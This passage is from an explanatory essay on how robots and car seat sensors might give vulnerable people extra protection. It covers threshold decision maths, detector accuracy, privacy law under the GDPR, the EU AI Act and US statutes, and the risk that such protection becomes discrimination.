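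If these results hold up in real crashes, a sensor that correctly recognises a belted six-year-old could make the child less safe by switching the airbag off, because the sensor was designed to protect against a type of airbag the car no longer has. Some systems can reduce the airbag's force instead. ManualsLib's *Occupant Classification Module (OCM) And Sensor*, from an owner's manual, describes one that may do this for a small passenger but never switches the airbag off. The manual warns that the system may still classify a child as an adult and inflate the airbag at full power.

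### Why a car seat is easier than a corridor

A seat sensor has a much easier task than a robot's camera, which has a couple of seconds to classify a stranger who may be partly hidden behind a trolley. The sensor measures only weight, which is closely related to the danger. The passenger sits in a known place, usually for minutes. The sensor doesn't need to identify the passenger or keep a record of them, and an indicator light shows the result in time for someone to correct it. Even so, engineers struggled for years to make seat sensors distinguish a child from a small woman.

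Weight is also a poor indicator of other vulnerabilities. A man of eighty with brittle ribs may weigh as much as a maintenance worker, and the sensor classifies them the same way. A woman in late pregnancy weighs more than usual, so the sensor is more likely to classify her as an ordinary adult. None of the dummies in the advanced rule represents a pregnant woman, although NHTSA's count of serious injuries includes an unbelted pregnant driver whose placenta tore away from the womb and whose unborn baby died.

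The problem is easier for a robot than for a car in one respect. If a car's airbag is too strong for a child and its sensor can't tell whether the passenger is a child or an adult, no setting is safe for both, because an adult may die if the airbag is off. A robot that can't tell how vulnerable someone in a corridor is can usually slow down, though the certainty required before it speeds up again depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

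## How sure must a machine be before it relaxes its threshold?

A robot should treat someone as sturdy only if the probability that they are vulnerable is below a cut-off, which depends on how much worse it is to miss a vulnerable person than to raise a false alarm. When a miss could mean a broken hip, the cut-off is so low that most detectors never justify letting the robot speed up. When the harm is milder, such as being startled by a chime, even a mediocre detector can be useful.

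### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of needless caution, such as the seconds a robot loses by slowing down for the maintenance worker. Let H be the cost of treating a vulnerable person as robust, and p the probability that the person ahead is vulnerable. A cautious robot has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because it wastes time only if the person is sturdy. A robot that carries on as normal has an expected cost of pH. Caution is therefore cheaper when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

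p > C / (C + H).

If H is 999 times C, the cut-off is 0.1%, so the robot should slow down for a man unless it is at least 99.9% sure that he is sturdy.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for doctors who have to treat a patient without being certain of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, use the same formula with different letters. Their cut-off is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one.

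A ratio of 999 can be reasonable for a nudge, even though most encounters end without contact. Suppose a broken hip is as bad as ten million five-second delays, which add up to about a year and a half of waiting. If a robot at normal speed breaks the hip of one in every 10,000 frail people it passes, the average harm per frail person is equivalent to 1,000 delays.

The designer has to avoid counting the chance of a fracture twice. If "vulnerable" means "has brittle bones", H should be an average over all encounters, including those in which nothing breaks. If it means "would break a hip in this encounter", H is the full harm of the fracture and p is much smaller. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about similar double counting when a disease is defined partly by the outcome that its treatment should prevent.

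### A detector that never changes the answer

Suppose a robot passes 10,000 people, of whom 5% are vulnerable, and its detector has a specificity of 90%. Without the detector, the robot should slow down for everyone, because 5% is far above the cut-off of 0.1%. The detector is useful only if a negative result brings the probability that a person is vulnerable below 0.1%.

The detector correctly passes 8,550 of the 9,500 sturdy people. If it also passes more than 8 of the 500 vulnerable ones, more than 1 in 1,000 of the people it passes are vulnerable, and the robot should still slow down for all of them. The detector therefore needs a sensitivity of about 98.3%. In general, the highest miss rate that still lets a negative result change the decision is

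specificity × (C / H) × (1 − base rate) / base rate.

The permitted miss rate here is 0.9 × (1/999) × 19, or 1.7%. Better specificity hardly helps, because even with no false alarms it would rise only to 1.9%.

The table gives the total cost of five policies, in units of C, for a serious harm and a milder one.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Cost if H = 999C | Cost if H = 49C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
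| Cautious with everyone | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Detector sensitivity 99% | 5 | 950 | 5,945 | 1,195 |
| Detector sensitivity 80% | 100 | 950 | 100,850 | 5,850 |
| Detector sensitivity 60% | 200 | 950 | 200,750 | 10,750 |
| Cautious with nobody | 500 | 0 | 499,500 | 24,500 |

With the serious harm, the expected loss from relying on the 80% detector is more than ten times the loss from slowing down for everyone. The detector would be worth using only where a smaller share of people are vulnerable. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for the lowest and highest base rates at which a test can change a decision. For this detector they are about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 220. Below that range, the robot should carry on as normal even after a positive result, and above it, the robot should slow down even after a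 negative one. The office block described at the start, where 1 person in 100 was vulnerable, is above the range.

### Milder harms and movable cut-offs

Startling someone with a chime is less serious than causing a fracture. If startling someone is 49 times as bad as staying silent unnecessarily, the cut-off is 2%, and a detector needs a sensitivity of only about 65% to be useful at the same base rate and specificity. If it is only nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%, so a robot without a detector should chime at everyone. A detector that recognised only a quarter of the sensitive people would then be an improvement, because the robot could stay silent for them.

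These examples treat the detector as a fixed yes-or-no test. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests give a score, so the user can choose a different balance of misses and false alarms for each base rate. Ignoring this makes tests look less useful than they are. A robot's designer could likewise set the detector to pass only people who look exceptionally sturdy.

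This helps much more with the milder harm, the chime, than with the serious one, the hip. With a detector whose AUC is 0.83, the best result in the study of walking silhouettes, the best cut-off for the serious harm would let the robot speed up for only about 1 in 80 sturdy people. For the milder harm, it could relax its threshold for about half of them. These figures assume a base rate of 5% and that the scores of vulnerable and sturdy people follow bell curves of equal width.

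### If nobody can measure C and H

No one knows exactly how many five-second delays are as bad as a broken hip, and people's estimates of such ratios can be very inconsistent. De Rooij and colleagues review studies in which doctors said how likely tuberculosis had to be before they would start treatment. The doctors typically answered 20% to 50%, whereas calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment gave 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors consider harm from wrongly treating someone worse than harm they fail to prevent. The same view would lead a robot's designer to protect people more readily, not less, because the robot causes harm by relaxing its threshold too far.

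Even so, designers can often reject a detector without agreeing on the ratio of H to C. At a base rate of 5%, the detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is useful only if H is between about 2.4 and 86 times C. Someone who puts the ratio at 100 and someone who puts it at a million should both ignore this detector and slow the machine down for everyone.

In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) apply the same idea to medical tests. They plot the benefit of a test across a range of cut-offs, alongside the benefits of treating everyone and treating no one. In their invented example, doctors use a statistical model to decide which men should have a biopsy for prostate cancer. Using the model is better than giving every man a biopsy unless the cut-off is below 2% or 3%, which Vickers and colleagues consider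 too low for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis. Doctors therefore only have to agree on a reasonable range of cut-offs.

The method is less decisive for a good detector. A detector with 99% sensitivity is worth using at a ratio of 1,000 but not at 2,000, so the designer has to make a value judgment about which ratio is right. The operator saves time while the passer-by takes the risk, which is a reason not to let the operator choose the ratio alone.

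### A cap on each person's risk

A different rule limits the risk to each vulnerable person, whatever the average cost. If the detector's sensitivity is s, the condition is

s × (risk when cautious) + (1 − s) × (risk when not) ≤ cap.

Suppose the risk of a broken hip is 1 in 10,000 per encounter when the robot moves normally, 1 in a million when it is cautious, and the cap is 1 in 100,000. The condition then holds if the detector's sensitivity is at least 91%. The base rate doesn't appear in it, so the two rules can disagree in either direction:

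| Base rate | Detector sensitivity | Minimising average cost (H = 999C) | Capping the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Slow down for everyone | May rely on the detector |
| 0.05% | 80% | Rely on the detector | Slow down for everyone |

In the second row, 50 people in 100,000 are vulnerable, and the detector misses 10 of them. At 90% specificity, relying on the detector costs about a fifth as much as slowing down for everyone, but each of the 50 faces twice the permitted risk on average. Under the cost rule, a person with a rare condition gets less protection because few others share it.

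*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, discusses both approaches. The case for a cap is that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, whereas weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. The case against it is that regulators tend to base caps on unrealistic worst cases, which causes alarm and disproportionate expense. A defender of the cost rule could add that a robot that moves slowly through an office for the sake of one visitor in 2,000 wastes time that might prevent more harm elsewhere.

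HSE combines the two. It suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is generally unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below that limit, those responsible must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under this approach, the robot would slow down for everyone in both rows of the table. In the first row, the risk is already below the limit, but reducing it further is worth the delay.

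*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) also uses both rules. Its planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It then weighs the total risk against how evenly the risk is spread among road users, because minimising the total alone could expose one person to a very high risk. The planner deliberately ignores age and other personal traits. The maximum therefore applies to an average pedestrian, and a man with brittle bones could face a higher risk than the planner calculates.

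Capping the detector's miss rate has the practical advantage that nobody has to put a number on how bad pain is. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) calls this the Neyman–Pearson approach, in which the designer limits one kind of error and minimises the other. But the cap may not hold for new people. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, shows that classifiers tuned to exactly 95% sensitivity on one set of data fall below 95% on average on new cases, because the tuning partly fits chance features of the original data.

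A designer who needs 98.3% should therefore aim higher and test the detector on people it has never seen. Even if the detector missed no one, the test would need at least 174 vulnerable people to show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1.7%. The silhouette study had 17 frail volunteers, and the accelerometer study in care homes had 25.

### Missing the same person every time

The formula for the cap uses an average over all vulnerable people, which can hide a serious risk to some of them. A sensitivity of 95% might mean that the detector misses each vulnerable person on one occasion in 20, or that it misses one vulnerable person in 20 on every occasion, perhaps because he has brittle bones but walks briskly.

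A care-home resident who meets the robot twice a day meets it 730 times a year. Under the risks assumed above, the resident has about a 0.4% chance of a broken hip in a year if the detector's misses occur at random. If it always misses the same people, they have a 7% chance and everyone else has about 0.07%. The detector's average sensitivity is the same in both cases, so a designer has to test the same people repeatedly to find out which case applies.

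A cap per encounter also isn't enough when the machine meets the same person repeatedly. Over 730 encounters a year, a cap of 1 in 100,000 allows a yearly risk of 0.7%. Geisslinger and colleagues count only the highest risk a road user faces at any moment along a planned path, because the risks from one moment to the next are closely related. That is reasonable for a single pass, but a resident's risk builds up over the year.

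### Confidence that matches reality

To apply a cut-off of 0.1%, the robot needs accurate probabilities as well as a detector that ranks people correctly. A detector is calibrated if, of the people it gives a 1% chance of being vulnerable, about 1% are. Vickers and colleagues show why the AUC can't reveal poor calibration. Dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be given a risk of 4%. A robot with the same fault would speed up for people whose true chance of being vulnerable was nearly ten times the cut-off.

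Moving a robot to another building can cause such an error. In the earlier examples, 1% of people in the office block and 10% of those in the health centre were vulnerable. If someone's appearance justifies an estimate of 0.1% in the office block, the same appearance justifies about 1.1% in the health centre, because the odds that a person there is vulnerable, before the robot looks at them, are 11 times as high.

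Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a robot act on a lower bound for its safety margin. For each possible action, the robot predicts a value that the true margin should fall below in at most a fraction α of trials. It takes the action only if that value is positive, and otherwise switches to a fallback. In the corridor, a 60-newton nudge left a margin of 0.4 for a sturdy man and −0.2 for a frail one. If the robot estimates a 3% chance that the man is frail, the lower bound is 0.4 when α is 5%, so the robot may proceed. When α is 1%, the bound is −0.2 and the robot must use the fallback. In this simple case α is equivalent to C / (C + H), so a designer who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm should set α at 0.1%.

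Other recent methods adjust the margin during an encounter. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use past prediction errors to set a margin that widens when a person's movements are hard to predict and shrinks when they become easier to predict. They aim to limit the probability of a violation at each moment, and criticise methods that limit only the average over time. In *CoCoNav* (2026), a robot moving through crowds updates its margins as its errors change, which bounds its long-run error rate under stated conditions.

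These methods work because a robot that predicts where someone will step can check its prediction a moment later. It can't correct its estimates of vulnerability in the same way, because it gets no feedback about whether a person's bones are brittle unless a bone breaks. Someone would have to supply the correct answers, for instance from medical records.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) sets stricter error limits for high-risk situations than for low-risk ones, because a single margin for all situations can be too cautious when the risk is low and too lax when it is high. A designer could do the same for high-risk places, but to do it for high-risk people, the robot would already have to know which people were at high risk.

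### Starting cautious

A robot can start with the cautious limit and relax that limit as it gathers evidence. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes a safety filter that becomes less restrictive as the robot's estimate of a person's hidden type, such as their intentions, becomes more certain. The approach depends on that estimate being accurate.

Repeated looks can make a weak detector much more useful if its errors are independent. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, each negative result multiplies the odds of vulnerability by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. An initial probability of 5% falls to 1.2% after one negative result, 0.26% after two and 0.06% after three, which is below the 0.1% cut-off.

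But if a tenth of vulnerable people look exactly like sturdy ones, the probability can't fall below 0.5% however many times the robot looks, and the robot should never speed up. It can relax its threshold only if no more than 1.9% of vulnerable people are indistinguishable from sturdy ones. Osteoporosis usually has no outward sign before a fracture, so this probably rules out relying on a camera to decide who can safely take a harder knock. Recognising small children is less of a problem because their height is visible.

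When a trolley blocks the camera's view, the image gives no evidence about whether a child is behind it, so the probability that one is there stays at the base rate. The robot's software mustn't treat "no child detected" as evidence that no child is there. If the base rate is 5% and the cut-off is 0.1%, the robot should slow down until the camera has a clear view.

The fallback has to be safe too. A robot that stops suddenly in a doorway may block someone's way out or trip the person behind it. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend fallback behaviour that is simple and easy for people to recognise. They also warn that a safety filter that intervenes only at the last moment may do so abruptly, or too late for any safe action. They propose testing robots with noisy sensors and blocked views, and checking that unnecessary caution subsides once the uncertainty is resolved. A robot that stayed slow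 after every blocked view would soon treat everyone as fragile, and would work as slowly as one with a single cautious threshold.

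## What does recognising vulnerability cost in privacy?

A robot has to examine everyone who comes near it to find the few people who need gentler treatment. European law treats a guess that someone is frail or pregnant as health data, even if the guess is wrong and the robot deletes it at once. An operator may struggle to find a legal ground for making such a guess. Engineers can keep most of the information inside the robot, but people nearby can still see whom it slows down for.

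### Examining a hundred people to find ten

In the earlier health-centre example, the robot has to assess all 100 passers-by to recognise 8 of the 10 who are vulnerable, and it wrongly flags 9 others. Most of the 100 are bystanders on their way to an appointment.

| Stage | What it might involve | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | Video, depth readings, sound | Faces, voices, which clinic a person visited |
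| Inferred | "Under 12", "frail", "pregnant", "distressed" | Facts the person has told nobody or doesn't know |
| Stored | Time, place and speed limit for each encounter | A pattern of visits, or a decline over months |
| Sent | Maps, error reports, video clips for training | Any of these, to the manufacturer and its contractors |

Data that leaves the robot can spread beyond the people meant to see it. In 2020, test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet, and contractors who labelled the images shared some of them online.

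An operator can also make a robot collect more data than its job requires. *Robots as AI Double Agents* (2023) shows in simulation how small changes to open-source planning software could make a robot arm's camera gather data on co-workers while the arm does its normal work. Someone who sees a robot turn its camera towards them can't tell whether it is avoiding a collision or collecting data on them.

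A home robot encounters fewer people but collects much more data about each one. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a 2025 report for British engineers, which notes that these robots collect data on health and daily routines. The report recommends that the law require encryption, secure storage and informed consent, but the owner's consent doesn't cover a visiting grandchild or a cleaner.

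### Who could use the label

Life and long-term-care insurers in the United States would be interested in a record of an old man's walking speed, because they can often charge sick people more, which health insurers generally can't do. An employer who learned early that a woman was pregnant could pass her over for promotion before she had told anyone, which would usually be illegal but hard to prove. A controlling partner could also find out, as the father in the Target story supposedly found out about his daughter's pregnancy.

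Courts can order companies to hand over records, which could include a robot's log of how it classified people. If a robot knocks down an old man it had classified as sturdy, the operator's lawyer may cite the log as evidence that he seemed well. In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages between a mother and her teenage daughter about abortion pills, and the mother later went to prison. In a similar case, police could seek a robot's log that recorded a woman as pregnant in March and not in May.

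No one seems to have documented a case in which a robot's estimate of vulnerability caused such harm, but few robots make these estimates yet.

### Health data, even when the guess is wrong

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and Britain kept a similar version after leaving the EU. Article 9 forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including health data, unless an exception applies.

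In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people's declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but Pinsent Masons reports that the Lithuanian court thought readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" fall under Article 9. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* lists health status among the facts this covers. A video of a man's walk is therefore likely to become health data when software uses it to estimate his frailty.

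According to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, the Court went further in a later case about Meta, holding that data can be sensitive whatever the company's intentions and even if the information revealed is inaccurate. The 9 people the robot wrongly flags in the health centre therefore have the same protection as the 8 it correctly recognises.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary cameras. European privacy regulators advised in 2020 that footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically health data, but becomes health data if the operator uses it to deduce something about the person's health. This test depends partly on the operator's purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's view that intent is irrelevant. A robot that estimates frailty falls under Article 9 on either view, but one that estimates only age or height normally doesn't,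 because neither is a special category of data.

### Which legal ground would an operator use?

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and health data also need an exception under Article 9. An operator can argue under Article 6 that it has a legitimate interest in not injuring people. Article 9 has no equivalent exception, so a safety reason alone isn't enough to permit the use of health data.

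Explicit consent is an exception, but a robot can't obtain it from a stranger in two seconds. Consent must also be freely given, and a patient who can reach the clinic only through the robot's corridor has little choice. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. A hospital may process a patient's data to provide care, but it would be harder to argue that a delivery robot is providing care to a visitor when it avoids a collision with them.

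The GDPR also allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if national or EU law provides for it. British law has such a provision for safeguarding children and adults at risk. It might cover a very frail man who can't protect himself, but it would be hard to apply to a healthy pregnant woman. A legislature could write a specific exception for robot safety, with limits on storage and reuse, and this would probably be more honest than stretching the existing ones.

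A person who runs a robot purely for household purposes is outside the GDPR, but the manufacturer is not if it receives the data.

### An estimate that lasts half a second

Suppose the robot estimates a man's frailty, sets its speed and erases everything half a second later. The GDPR counts collecting, using and erasing personal data as processing, so erasing the data quickly doesn't exempt the estimate. The operator could argue that the data identify nobody, but that argument is weak if a camera captures a clear face and much stronger if a simple sensor detects only that something shorter than 1.4 metres is ahead.

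In 2025, some French tobacconists wanted to use a similar system, cameras that estimated customers' ages. aivancity's *Technology Under Scrutiny* reports that the French data protection authority, CNIL, opposed the cameras even though they were designed not to record images or identify anyone. According to PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops*, CNIL's main objections were that the cameras scanned everyone, including people who were obviously adults, with no way to object, and that they were redundant, because shopkeepers still had to ask for proof of age when an estimate was uncertain. CNIL concluded that the cameras were neither necessary nor proportionate, according to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025).

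The comparison with a robot isn't exact, because a robot can't ask a passer-by for medical proof of vulnerability the way a shopkeeper can ask for an identity card. But it can slow down for everyone instead. By the earlier break-even calculation, it should usually do so when failing to recognise a vulnerable person could mean a broken hip, so it is hard to argue that examining people is necessary. Recognition is more useful for deciding when to chime, but the harm it prevents there is milder, so scanning everyone's health is harder to justify.

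### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The bans on the uses discussed here have applied since February 2025, but most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

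Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups using data about their bodies or behaviour, such as their face or walk. The Act bans using it to infer some traits, including race, religion and sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover health, but categorising people by health is on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that checks patients' gait for early signs of disease. Age estimation isn't high-risk under this heading because age isn't a special category under the GDPR.

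The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. A robot in the health centre that inferred anger from a nurse's face would therefore need one of those reasons. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the exceptions as narrowly defined, so a well-meant use won't necessarily qualify. The Act doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions. Detecting an obvious gesture isn't emotion recognition either, unless the system uses the gesture to infer an emotion.

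The table applies these rules to designs discussed earlier. Most answers are interpretations, because courts haven't ruled on such robots and the Commission's guidelines are still a draft. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

| What the robot does | Health data under the GDPR? | High-risk biometric use under the AI Act? |
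|---|---|---|
| Slows for any head below 1.4 metres | Probably not | No |
| Estimates age from a face | Normally not | No |
| Recognises a walking frame and slows down | Probably | Probably not, if it recognises only the object |
| Classifies a walk as frail | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises pregnancy from body shape | Yes | Probably |
| Stops chiming when someone covers their ears | Possibly | Probably not, if it infers no emotion |

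Simple rules based on height, objects or gestures attract less regulation than attempts to work out what is wrong with someone.

The 2026 amendments may take many robots out of the last column, because they moved machinery to a part of the Act where few of its provisions apply directly. On a literal reading, this would exempt a frailty detector from the biometric rules if it is a safety component of a machine that needs outside certification. The Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements to EU machinery law by 2 August 2028.

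Where the Act does apply, it has required operators since August 2026 to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The amendments delayed a duty to mark AI-generated content, but AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that they didn't delay the other transparency duties.

### Must a designer consider vulnerability without looking for it?

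Article 9 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to consider whether their system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. But Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the most direct way of finding out who belongs to some of those groups. A designer could reasonably feel that the two laws conflict.

The AI Act's duty concerns groups, so it conflicts with privacy less than it seems to. A manufacturer can consult frail people, use child dummies in crash tests and set limits for the kinds of people likely to be in a health centre, all without the robot classifying individuals in the corridor. In the English negligence case *Haley*, the workmen similarly had to protect blind pedestrians in general from their trench.

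Safety conflicts with privacy if a group can be protected only by identifying its members. For example, an airbag that saves an adult can kill a child, so protecting both requires telling them apart. A robot that can slow down for everyone usually doesn't need to identify vulnerable people.

The 2026 amendments let developers process special-category data, including health data, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, won't do. Developers must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A company could use this provision to check whether its detector misses frail women more often than frail men, but not to scan passers-by for frailty.

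### Face data and children's data in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so privacy rules depend on the state, the type of data and who holds it. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers and health insurers but not a shop that estimates its customers' frailty.

Illinois has the best-known law on face data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation is negligent or $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation for damages. The law excludes physical descriptions such as height, and information captured from a patient in a healthcare setting. A company using a robot in an Illinois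 health centre might therefore need releases from visitors but not from patients.

A face scan that only estimates age may fall outside the Illinois law. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. Texas also requires consent before a business captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can enforce that requirement.

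Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closer to the European approach. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, including through machine learning, if the information can reasonably be linked to a consumer. The law could apply to a shop's robot that inferred pregnancy and linked it to a customer, even if the robot never used a medical record.

The main federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), applies to online services aimed at children under 13 and to other services that know they are collecting a child's data. They generally need a parent's verifiable consent. The Federal Trade Commission updated its COPPA rule in 2025 to include biometric identifiers such as face templates and gait patterns. A connected toy robot can easily fall under COPPA, but a delivery robot that processes everything internally may not.

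The knowledge test gives some companies an incentive not to estimate users' ages. A general-purpose service that does so may learn that a user is a child and take on duties it would otherwise have avoided. Negligence law creates the same problem for an operator whose log marks a man as frail.

### Keeping the data on the robot

Processing on the device keeps raw video away from the manufacturer, but the robot may still send out maps or other summaries. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) used 120 simulated home scenes to test how much such summaries reveal. A navigation program worked equally well with each of three kinds of map. An attacker with a slightly altered copy of a map could match it to the right home 53% of the time with the most private kind and 97% with the least private.

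Removing detail from the map didn't reliably protect privacy. In one set of simulated houses, a map that showed only which spaces were connected leaked more than one with rescaled coordinates, but in a second set it leaked less. The attacker used a copy of the same map, so these results don't show how easily someone could recognise a real home from a later visit.

The same study found that coarse outputs reveal less. When the robot sent a target region instead of the name of the object it was looking for, the attacker's score for guessing the type of object fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.08, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Software that infers pregnancy could likewise send "slow down" instead of "pregnant", since a speed limit is enough to control the motors. But the software still makes the inference before discarding it, so a coarse output reduces the damage from a leak without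 removing the need for a legal ground.

### Deletion, depth and radar

Deleting data promptly protects people if insurers or courts later request it, because the operator has nothing to hand over. It also makes accidents harder to investigate. If the robot breaks someone's hip, both the operator and the victim's lawyer will want to know whether the detector missed that person. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A reasonable compromise is to store the speed limit and the robot's movements for a short period, and keep video only after a collision.

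Replacing cameras with depth sensors or radar hides skin and most facial detail, but these sensors can still capture body shape and movement. The silhouette studies assessed frailty from outlines alone, and one of them used networks built to identify individuals. A depth image can also show a pregnant belly, and some radar can measure breathing through clothes.

Sensors can also reveal things their designers never meant them to. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, describes an attack that used a robot vacuum cleaner's laser scanner as a microphone. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate slightly, and the attackers recovered spoken digits from the effect of those vibrations on the reflected laser light. Such attacks require access to the raw readings, so privacy depends on the robot's security as well as the choice of sensor. An attacker could learn less from a sensor that can measure only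 whether something is below 1.4 metres.

### What onlookers learn from the robot's behaviour

Even a robot that stores and sends no data reveals its estimate of a person's vulnerability when it acts on that estimate. The shop cameras that CNIL rejected used a red or green light to show whether a customer seemed old enough, and a robot that slows down for some people but not others also gives a visible signal.

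*What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (2018) examines a robotic wheelchair that avoids occupied bedrooms. Someone who knows this rule can work out whether a room is occupied by watching the wheelchair, without seeing the sensor data. In the corridor, someone who knows that the robot slows down for vulnerable people can learn about their health by watching it. The table uses the detector from the opening section, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

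| Place | Chance that a given person is vulnerable | Chance after the robot slows down for them |
|---|---|---|
| Office block | 1% | 7% |
| Health centre | 10% | 47% |
| Nursery school | 50% | 89% |

False alarms give people some privacy because they make the signal ambiguous, so a more accurate detector makes a graded threshold safer but also more revealing. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity both rose to 99%, the figure for the health centre would rise from 47% to 92%.

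An observer can learn more from repeated encounters. In the office block, a colleague who sees the robot slow down for the same woman on three mornings could put the chance that she is vulnerable at 84%, if the detector's errors are independent. The colleague can also use her appearance to narrow down why the robot slows. If she is 30 and walks easily, the colleague can rule out childhood and most frailty, which leaves pregnancy as a likely explanation.

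Designers can make slowing down a weaker sign of vulnerability by having the robot slow down for other reasons too. Suppose the robot in the health centre also slows for 40 of the remaining 83 people because of corners and trolleys. About 9 of the 57 people it slows for are then vulnerable, or 16%, not far above the base rate of 10%. But the robot now loses time with more than half of the people it meets. If it slowed down for everyone, observers could not use its speed to infer who is vulnerable.

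Speech is easier to conceal than movement. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) describes a tutoring robot that detects a bystander, turns its body and screen away from them, and shows critical feedback silently instead of reading it aloud. The bystander doesn't learn what the student got wrong, though the sudden turn may suggest that the feedback was bad. The robot also has to detect the bystander to protect the student's privacy.

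## When does extra protection become discrimination?

Extra protection is most likely to become discrimination when it puts the protected person at a disadvantage. If a robot slows down for a woman because it has classified her as pregnant, the operator usually loses a few seconds. If it refuses to carry her, or her employer moves her to another job, she loses a ride or a job she may have wanted. American employment law has long barred employers from making that choice for women, however good their intentions.

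### Three kinds of complaint

People object to graded thresholds for quite different reasons, and solving one problem may not help with the others.

One complaint is that age-estimation software misjudges some groups of children more often than others, so a robot that relied on it would protect those children less. Inferring age from voices has a similar problem. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models that respond to speech. Most could tell whether a speaker was male or female, but five struggled to recognise elderly speakers, and two of those five also struggled to recognise children.

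Someone else may object that the robot classifies him correctly but treats him worse as a result. It might talk to the eighty-year-old man as if he were a child, or offer hot tea to everyone in the room except him. A more accurate detector would make this happen more often.

The teenager may not want a machine to judge him at all, even if it judges correctly and treats him well. To meet that objection, the robot would have to stop classifying people.

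Better software can reduce unequal errors, but it can't make an imperfect detector equal in every respect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the older women in a building and 10% of the older men are frail, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for both sexes. Out of 1,000 women it flags 240, of whom 160 are frail. Out of 1,000 men it flags 170, of whom 80 are frail. The robot's extra caution is therefore needless for a third of the flagged women and more than half of the flagged men. A designer could equalise those shares only by accepting different rates of misses or false alarms for men and women. If the extra caution is only a minor inconvenience, equal miss rates probably matter more, because a frail person the detector misses could suffer a broken bone.

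### The battery factory that barred fertile women

*International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (Blackmun, 1991) is the leading American case on unwanted protection. It concerns a battery manufacturer that first warned women about exposure to lead, which can harm a fetus, and later excluded them from jobs that involved it. In 1977, the company began to require women who wanted these jobs to sign a statement that they knew about the risk. It said at the time that it would probably be illegal to treat every woman who could become pregnant as though she would.

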